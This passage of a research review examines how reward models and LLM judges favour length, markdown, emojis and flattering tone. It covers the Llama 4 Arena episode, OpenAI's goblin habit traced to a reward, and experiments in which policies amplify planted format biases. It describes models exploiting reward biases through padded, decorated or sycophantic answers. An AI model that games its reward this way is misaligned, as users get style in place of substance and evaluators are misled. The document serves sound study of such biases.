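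Balancing the data for length removed the correlation between score and length on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but on RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. A balanced dataset therefore does not guarantee an unbiased reward model. On WebGPT, balancing also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. Apparently the model had learned little from these labels besides length or features correlated with it.

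In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of such biases in Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many leading open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, they counted how often annotators chose the answer with a given feature when the other answer lacked it. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time and the one with more technical jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that attributed all of this association to the feature itself would add 0.64 to the score for a list and 0.18 for jargon, whatever the annotators' reasons were.

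The researchers compared these associations with choices between answers that a language model had rewritten to differ mainly in one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or excessive agreement with the user. On average, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of reward models trained on Skywork. The opposite signs matter more than the sizes, because they mean the reward models tended to favour features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

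The features differed in ways the average does not show. People's choices followed list structure much more closely in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, and jargon less closely. The counts from the training data may therefore have understated the appeal of lists and overstated that of jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when little else varies. The two sets also used different people and prompts, so the rewriting may not have caused the change.

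### Format on the leaderboards

A leaderboard that ranks models only by wins gives developers a reason to adopt whatever format wins. On the original AlpacaEval, even the losing answers averaged 239 words, more than the winning answers on Arena. However, the two use different prompts, and every AlpacaEval comparison includes one of GPT-4's own answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the top-ranking models there all used bold type, lists and exclamation marks heavily. Google's Gemma models used more emojis than the Llama and Mistral models.

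Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives more recent figures from human voters. Users of the company's chat application sometimes see two answers, one from the model they are talking to and one from another model, and can choose one or declare a tie. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 per cent of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent.

To estimate the role of style, Scale AI extended the Bradley–Terry formula with the differences between the two answers in length, number of markdown elements, and loading time. Higher values of all three were associated with more wins. Holding length constant moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Holding markdown constant moved o3, a reasoning model that did not consistently format its answers in markdown, from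 ninth to fifth.

Slower answers won more often, even though waiting doesn't make an answer more useful. Scale AI guesses that users take the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but concedes that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the associations with style. For instance, slower models might put more work into an answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the ordinary versions only on harder prompts, which were uncommon. Still, the association with loading time may be partly due to something else, and the same could be true of the other two associations, including the one with length.

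### The Llama 4 episode

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Meta second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers who read the fine print noticed that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

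Arena responded within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said it would tighten its policies, and promised to test the public version.

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena", as the site was then known. The Verge said Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team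 had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Published comparisons give some idea of what the customisation involved. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth when Arena's style control held features such as length and formatting constant. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that it also dropped when the analysis controlled for emojis and emotional tone as well, as did Grok-3, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Arena cautions that a positive tone may correlate with better answers.

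When the public version of Maverick joined the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd. Ranks exaggerate such differences because the scores of neighbouring models are often very close, as The Decoder points out. Even so, the experimental model fell only three places under style control, far less than the gap to 32nd place, so length and markdown probably explain only part of its success. The rest could come from its tone, better content or both.

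Meta customised an experimental version of Maverick for human votes, and that version wrote long, decorated answers. According to Meta's announcement, the company trained Maverick to imitate example answers, then used online reinforcement learning, then DPO. The announcement doesn't specify the rewards used for the experimental version, so it is unclear whether Meta rewarded that format deliberately or whether the format emerged from optimising a preference score.

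### A verbal habit traced to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into the company's own rewards. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. Such metaphors seldom change what an answer claims, so the habit counts as a feature of tone.

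The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the investigators found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, whose prompt asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

The investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked. These outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI describes no test that changed only the word. The evidence is still much more direct than in the Llama 4 case, because the investigators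 could see the reward and compare its scores within a task.

The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and an occasional mention of a goblin may have suited people who had chosen the Nerdy personality. The creature words became a problem because the model repeated them and also used them with everyone else. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit grew partly because training rewarded some answers that contained the words, the model then produced more of them, and some of those outputs became examples for later models to imitate.

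OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, whose example answers contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

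## Experiments that change only the format

Counts of features and style-controlled rankings compare answers that may differ in content as well as format. A paired edit avoids this problem, and takes four steps:

1. Choose an answer that has the feature, such as bold type.
2. Make a copy without the feature and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask a judge which version is better, or have a reward model score both.
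4. Repeat this with many answers, and compare the win rate of the version with the feature against 50 per cent.

Chance alone shifts the win rate by a few points. If a judge picked at random in 200 pairs, the win rate would fall between about 43 and 57 per cent in 95 experiments out of 100.

### Six features and seven preference models

Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs for each feature from seven open models' answers to Arena prompts, and tested seven judges and reward models on them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature, counting each tie as half a win.

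| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic (language model trained to judge) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model (compares two answers directly) | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM (reward model that scores several aspects) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
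| FsfairX (Bradley–Terry reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias (Bradley–Terry reward model) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr (DPO model used as a reward model) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six features. Its 89.5 per cent for bold consists of 80 per cent wins, 19 per cent ties and 1 per cent losses. With lists it declared a tie in 53 per cent of pairs, but when it did choose, it nearly always chose the list. (The detailed breakdown of wins and ties doesn't quite match the main results for lists. It implies a win rate of 71 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, and it gives 82 instead of 50 for Zephyr.)

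The four models used as reward models never produced a tie, because they give each version a numerical score and even a tiny difference decides the winner. ArmoRM's 98 per cent preference rate for bold therefore may not reflect a stronger preference than GPT-4 Turbo's.

Some reward models showed the opposite preference. FsfairX preferred the version without the emoji in 85 per cent of pairs, so training a policy against it would favour dropping emojis. FsfairX was trained on RLHFlow-Preference, where emojis and exclamation marks are slightly more common in rejected answers and the other four features are slightly more common in preferred ones. Its preferences match the direction of these differences for all six features. The difference for emojis is about one answer in 800, yet FsfairX's preference in the paired edits is very consistent.

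That match suggests that reward models pick up even weak associations in their training data, but not every model shows it. Zephyr's training used UltraFeedback, and its results agree with that dataset for links and affirmative phrases but contradict it for bold type, emojis and exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's preference for exclamation marks as consistent with UltraFeedback, although the dataset's rejected answers contain more of them than its preferred answers do.

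OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data designed to counter several biases, though not formatting in particular. The win rate for bold fell from 95.5 per cent with FsfairX to 77.5 per cent with OffsetBias, but the win rate for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 per cent. So a model can still have a strong format bias after debiasing training.

### Markdown against plain prose

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran a similar experiment between April and June 2025, with five general-purpose models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. It wrote each answer once in markdown and once in plain prose, with the same content. Each judge saw the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose,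 so it runs from −1 to +1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 (a win rate of 88 per cent on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use), Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72 (86 per cent), Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 (84 per cent), Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 (70 per cent) and GPT-4o +0.10 (55 per cent). Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04.

The low figure for position bias may be a little misleading. Soumik measured it by showing the judge the same text twice, and a judge can easily recognise identical answers and call a tie. Order seems to have mattered more on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. GPT-4o declared ties in 4 per cent of cases when it saw each pair in one order, but the figure rose to 21 per cent when Soumik ran both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

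The judges' preference for markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored +1.00 on mathematics, meaning they chose markdown every time. On creative writing they scored +0.25 and 0, while GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Each figure comes from only ten questions, but the pattern makes sense if headings and lists help more in a worked solution than in a story. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may prefer markdown on technical questions because it makes the answers easier to read.

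To find out whether human readers share the preference, Soumik and one volunteer each looked at 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. One picked markdown 63 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, for a combined 57 per cent. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown 97 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 53 per cent. Soumik concludes that four of the five judges are biased relative to human readers.

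Two annotators judged only 30 pairs, which is too few to settle much. Soumik's 13-point margin of error treats their 60 verdicts as independent. It is narrow enough to separate these two people from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but two people are too few to show how much readers differ, so the result is weak evidence about readers in general. The annotators agreed on 53 per cent of the pairs, about what chance would produce. They may have been nearly indifferent, or they may have had firm but different tastes. One of them also knew the hypothesis, and shuffling the order of the answers does not hide which one has headings. If the sample was spread evenly over the five subjects, it contained about six pairs from each, too few to check the one subject where Soumik suspects that markdown really helps.

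The two annotators saw headings and bold type on a screen, whereas the language-model judges received the hash marks and asterisks that produce them.

These percentages would be hard to compare even in a much larger survey, because the judges may just be applying a slight preference more consistently than people do. To measure how strong the preference is, an experiment has to give the preferred format to the response with worse content.

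### Giving the worse answer the better format

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models this way. One example uses Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct one-sentence explanation 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised it to 4.66. The vague clause raised the score 19 times as much as the error lowered it.

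The benchmark extends this to 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, coding and safety. For each prompt, there is a correct and an incorrect answer. In chat, for instance, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, the researchers induced a model to insert factual errors, and human annotators checked both versions. Each answer then appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations:

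| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the hard ones. The score for each difficulty level is the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the correct answer higher.

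Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best average in 2024, scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal ones and 46.6 on hard ones. It made mistakes in a quarter of the normal comparisons, where style favoured neither answer, and its accuracy was 28 points lower when style favoured the wrong answer. A hard score near 50 per cent means, roughly, that the wrong answer's advantage in style cancelled out the right answer's advantage in content. The model's hard scores in mathematics and coding were 28.4 and 30.7, so style usually outweighed content in those areas.

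A high hard score alone does not show that a model judges content well. A model that ignored style would have the same accuracy on all three splits. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4 on hard comparisons, the best of the top 20, but only 57.5 on easy ones. It apparently preferred plainer or shorter answers, which is also a format bias. Attempts to correct format bias can have the same problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods consistently raised hard scores on RM-Bench and lowered easy ones.

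RM-Bench changes more than format, however. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, and in chat this cut the average correct answer from 351 tokens to 40, so much of the content must have gone too. In the hard comparisons that use these summaries, the reward model chooses between a short correct answer and a much fuller one that contains an error, and a reader might reasonably hesitate over some of them. Only one of the three hard combinations compares two detailed answers that differ in markdown. Even there, removing the markdown from answers to the safety questions reduced the average correct answer from 385 tokens to 172, which seems too large a drop to come from the formatting symbols alone.

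Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict how well policies trained with these reward models perform. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older benchmark that doesn't vary style. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since it comes from four reward models. Researchers still use RM-Bench, for example in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

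### How often a format reverses a correct verdict

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of answers that people have already ranked. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases. To test for beauty bias, the paper's term for bias toward attractive formatting, the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove formatting from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They then measured the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

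Among 18 judges and reward models, the share ranged from 12.2 per cent for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 61.9 per cent for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 22.1 per cent of its correct verdicts. Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to this weakness. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, both ranked 82.2 per cent of the unedited pairs correctly, but the edits reversed 20.4 per cent of the first model's correct verdicts and 35.2 per cent of the second's. (*One Bias After Another* (2026), an audit of five reward models, likewise reports persistent biases in models near the top of the rankings.)

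The benchmark's percentages may understate the bias because of how the pairs were filtered. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the edited pairs, and the researchers kept only those in which it still preferred the better answer, which left 304 of the 500 formatting pairs. The filter is meant to discard edits that damaged the content. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown in Soumik's experiment, so the filter may also have discarded pairs in which the formatting misled it, and these are the pairs that would best reveal the bias.

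But some reversals are not due to bias, because a judge that finds two answers almost equally good may change its verdict after any small edit. Across all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For one of the newer Skywork models, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The measure counts only the changes from right to wrong.

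An experiment with deliberately flawed answers approaches the trade-off from the other side, by comparing how much different defects cost. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare such answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. An answer that is too short may leave out something the user needs, so part of that penalty could be fair. The penalty for grammar is harder to defend when the alternative is a false claim. (Wu and Aji propose rating such qualities separately.)

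### Restyled research ideas

Wording that makes an idea sound more important can also sway judges. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SciStyleBench, a set of 600 research ideas taken from machine-learning conference papers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 variants of each idea. Some change only the presentation, for instance by making it wordier, more visionary or more confident. Others change the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. Mixed variants change both, for instance by presenting an empty idea in grand language.

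The researchers use three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and that of a simple paraphrase.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the judge gives a higher score to the version with better substance.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a good idea in plain language scores higher than a poor idea in persuasive language.

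Averaged over four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background literature, the results were 0.566, 0.504 and 0.554. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that often gives equal scores can fall well below 50 per cent, and the last two results don't necessarily mean the judges were guessing, even though they are near 50 per cent. The judges differed widely. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the good plain idea higher 94 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 1 per cent of the time.

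OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, shows why the Style Bias Index needs the other two measures. When it received a fixed set of papers as background, its index was only 0.078, but its other two scores were zero because it gave nearly everything the same score. A judge can therefore have a low index because it is insensitive to everything, including style.

Restyling also changed which ideas a judge would select. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas before and after a change in style, and found that 4.6 per cent of the top five and 15.9 per cent of the top 30 differed. This matters if a laboratory uses the judge to decide which ideas to test.

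One of the variants makes an idea sound more certain. This can change what the idea claims, so a judge that responds to the added certainty may be responding to content.

### Better prompts for judges

Soumik tested whether several more careful prompts would make judges less sensitive to presentation. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the markdown bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49. Running each comparison in both orders changed the style bias by at most 0.06, which is expected because that method is meant to correct position bias.

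A combined method used step-by-step analysis, a list of five criteria and judging the answers in both orders. It left Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown at 0.74 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's to 0.73. Yet it also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent. Agreement with people is therefore not a good test of whether a prompt has removed a format bias.

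Soumik's results for length complicate matters further. In these tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded short answers with filler. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred the longer versions, with scores of +0.44, +0.40 and +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter ones at −0.12, despite its strong liking for markdown. Step-by-step analysis moved GPT-4o to +0.26 and Claude to +0.06. The prompt that reduced Claude's markdown bias thus made it slightly more favourable to filler. (All five judges usually recognised when a longer answer was better. They chose a complete answer over one cut to about 40 per cent of its length in at least 88 per cent of cases.)

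Soumik recommends either giving all answers the same formatting or telling judges to disregard formatting. None of the strategies in Soumik's study tests that instruction, but Ji and colleagues tried a similar one, prompting judges to consider the influence of style before scoring. The average Style Bias Index rose from 0.566 to 0.581, so the prompt didn't reduce the bias, and the other two measures improved only slightly.

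Ji and colleagues had more success with a small trained model that identifies the style of an idea and gives the judge a description of that style and a warning. This lowered the index to 0.501 and raised the other two measures to 0.759 and 0.899. When a general-purpose language model wrote the descriptions instead, the index rose to 0.999. They suspect that the judges overcorrected because they reacted too strongly to the warnings.

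Zhou and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less susceptible to bias overall. The evidence on formatting bias is mixed, since Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't list as a reasoning model, had the lowest rate.

### When an edit changes more than the format

Everything so far depends on the second step of the procedure, which is to leave the rest of the answer unchanged. This is easy for bold type, since a program can delete the asterisks. It is harder for lists, because turning one into prose usually requires new connecting words, and harder still for length or tone. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they removed their features. If removing a list also made the sentences awkward, a judge might prefer the original for its better prose.

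Experimenters often use a language model to do the editing, and it doesn't always follow their instructions. In 16 of Soumik's 50 length pairs, the answer that was meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score the pairs by their actual length. In SciStyleBench, human annotators judged that about 93 per cent of the restyled ideas they checked kept their scientific substance. For the variant with the most hype, 87.5 per cent did, and only 82.5 per cent seemed equal in quality to the original. Some of the change in a judge's scores may therefore reflect real differences in content or quality.

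*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. A language model writes an answer in markdown, then makes a plain version by removing the markdown symbols without rephrasing. A program checks that no symbols remain. The researchers also inspected 50 random pairs by hand and found no change in meaning. This procedure doesn't work for features that are part of the wording.

For those features, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting the answer twice. One example tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't. The original review was full of typing errors, started with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. With an ordinary paired edit, starting with a vowel would therefore appear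 to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

Write R for the reward, Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite without it. For an answer that starts out with the feature, the ordinary estimate and the double-rewrite estimate are

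ordinary: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For an answer that starts without the feature, RATE computes R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). Averaging these differences over many answers gives the estimated effect of the feature.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the feature, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. The score is then the sum of one part that depends on the feature and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and another that depends on the unwanted changes. The second part has the same average in both rewrites, so subtracting one rewrite's average score from the other's cancels it.

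Reber and colleagues tested this by adding more and more typing errors to reviews that start with a vowel. The ordinary estimate became increasingly negative, while RATE stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on length. As they made long reviews in the sample more likely to be positive, the ordinary estimate drifted slightly away from zero and RATE did not.

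They then applied the method to several leading reward models. Length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of average scores for long and short answers suggested, and they think reported length bias may come mainly from such comparisons. They also found that OffsetBias improved on FsfairX's treatment of length less than it first appeared to, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

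The first assumption is doubtful for length, though. A rewriter has to cut content to shorten an answer, then invent content to lengthen the result. These unwanted changes differ between the two directions, so they may not cancel. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model values bold type more in an answer with good grammar. RATE is safer for features that a rewriter can add and remove without changing the information. For many of these, such as bold type, deleting the formatting symbols is safer still.

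RATE also measures only the reward model. Reber and colleagues leave open how strongly a given sensitivity affects a language model trained against that reward.

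## Experiments that train on a format bias

Zhang and colleagues planted a format bias in preference labels and traced it to the reward model and then to the policy. They started with the 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose GPT-4 grades differed by more than one point and removed every sample that contained the format under study. They then added to this baseline a few pairs built like their paired edits, always labelling the version with bold type or a list as the better one. For the reward model, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model for one pass through the mixture.

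The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 paired edits per format. Bold and lists were added to the training data of separate models.

| Injected share of the data | Bold preferred (%) | List preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5 |

An injection rate of 0.7 per cent amounts to at most about 500 pairs. Each training step used 128 pairs, so on average it contained fewer than one injected pair.

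So few injected pairs can work because nothing else in the data opposes the bias. The other 99.3 per cent of pairs contain no bold type, so they give no direct information about what bold is worth. In the injected pairs, the content is equal and the bold version always wins, so the only way to reduce the loss is to raise the bonus for bold, and a larger bonus always reduces it further. In ordinary datasets, labellers disagree and some bold answers lose, so a bias would probably need more data than it did in this experiment.

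Ordinary data may produce an equally strong bias. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the formatted answers in the UltraFeedback base and apparently injected no pairs. The reward model still preferred bold in 89 per cent of the paired edits and lists in 92.5 per cent.

The filtered baseline still leaned towards bold, at a rate of 57.5 per cent in 200 pairs, and the researchers conclude that deleting formatted samples does not fully remove the bias. The evidence is thin, because that rate is barely outside the range that chance usually produces with 200 pairs. If the lean is real, it may come from the Llama chat model itself, which already used bold in about 43 per cent of its answers.

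### From the reward model to the policy

The effect on a policy is a better guide to the size of a format bonus than a paired edit, which even a tiny bonus can decide. For best-of-n sampling, Zhang and colleagues drew up to 256 answers per prompt from the Llama chat model. With a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Both shares also rose with the baseline reward model, though typically by less.

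These increases are modest. If every sample had a 43 per cent chance of using bold, selecting for bold alone would return a bold answer 99 per cent of the time with only eight samples. The actual figure is lower, probably because other differences between the answers often outweigh the bonus and because the use of bold depends on the prompt. If none of the 256 answers to a short factual question contains bold type, the bonus cannot affect which one is selected.

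For offline DPO, the researchers sampled five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the Llama chat model on these pairs. They did this with each of four reward models: the baseline, one biased towards bold, one towards lists, and one towards both. All four trained models used more bold type and more lists than the original. Planting the bias towards bold increased bold type beyond what the baseline reward model produced.

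Zhang and colleagues take the increase in lists under the baseline reward model as further evidence that filtering is not enough. But that reward model had shown no preference for lists in the paired edits (51 per cent). Answers with lists may simply have scored higher because they were longer or more thorough. A format can therefore spread during training even if the reward model doesn't favour it, so the difference from the baseline run is a better measure of the planted bias's effect.

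### Why online training went further

The Llama chat model already formatted heavily, so for the online experiments Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 trained only on example answers. This version used bold in 0.37 per cent of its answers. They used the reward model biased towards both formats and kept the number of reward queries equal across methods. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO, an online method, used 20,000 prompts per round and sampled new answers from the latest policy each time.

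In the table, the AlpacaEval column shows the estimated win rate at equal length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
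| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Both online methods increased bold type far more than offline DPO did. The pattern is weaker for lists, where PPO ended only two points above offline DPO.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since online methods keep producing new answers as the policy changes and so exploit the reward model's biases more efficiently. A rough calculation shows how this can happen without more reward queries. If 0.37 per cent of answers use bold, just under 2 per cent of prompts will have at least one bold answer among five samples. The bonus for bold can therefore affect the choice on only about 1,100 of offline DPO's 60,000 prompts. After one round of iterative DPO, the policy was about as biased as the finished offline model, which used bold in 4.2 per cent of its answers. At that rate, 19 per cent of prompts yield at least one bold answer,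 or nearly 3,900 of the next 20,000. Each round makes bold more common, so the next round has more comparisons that reward it.

Two other differences between the runs could have widened the gap. After each round of iterative DPO, the researchers made the latest policy the new reference model for the KL penalty. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds of bold by e^(b/β), so three rounds multiply them by e^(3b/β), the same as one round with a third of the penalty. Offline DPO raised the odds of bold about twelvefold. Three such steps would have brought the share to 86 per cent, well above the actual 27, so the moving reference could in principle account for the whole gap. PPO was closer to the offline set-up in this respect, but its KL coefficient started at 0.01, against 0.1 for DPO. Common online recipes therefore amplified the bias more than offline DPO in this experiment, but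 it is unclear how much of the difference was due to sampling from the current policy.

The online comparison also has no run with the baseline reward model, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the planted pairs. They may have contributed little. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that an earlier project, RLHFlow, had trained from the same starting point with iterative DPO and a reward model that was not deliberately biased. That model used bold in 41.5 per cent of its answers, more than any of the policies in the table. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also gives examples in which DPO with an uncorrected reward model made answers from Llama 3 and Gemma 2 longer and added bold type and paragraph breaks.

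These format rates do not measure a loss of quality. Iterative DPO made bold type about seventy times as common, but the model's AlpacaEval win rate also tripled and its mathematics score rose. PPO lost three points on GSM8K, but no evidence links that loss to formatting. Some of the AlpacaEval gains may come from bold type and lists, since the GPT-4 judge favors both and the score controls for length but not format. The runs show a change of style, but not whether it amounts to reward hacking, because no readers took part.

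The policies were also small. Zhang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to run the online experiments on larger models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama. OpenAI's account of the goblins suggests that a rewarded habit can spread in a commercial model too.

### From two bold headings to eighty

A model trained to prefer a format can use it far more than any example in its training data does. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer before training to 81.1 afterwards, as it turned nearly every word into a heading.

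The control runs show that the direction of the preference caused the increase in headings. With the labels reversed, the average number of headings fell to 1.1, and with three headings in both answers it stayed at 6.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers, without any comparison, lowered the average to 4.4. The DPO loss rewards shifting probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and has no term that makes three headings a target. The result is a very pure example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since nobody had compared answers with anywhere near eighty headings.

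The labels in these experiments were perfectly consistent, which makes them a poor model of human preferences. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) planted a milder bias. It added a signature with a first name to every UltraFeedback answer and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured names typical of women by about 1 in log-odds. When the content was equal, they would choose such a name roughly 73 per cent of the time. The starting models signed about half of their answers with these names. After DPO, the probability of such a signature was 96 per cent for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 97 per cent for one with 8 billion. The formula for the ideal policy predicts this kind of amplification.

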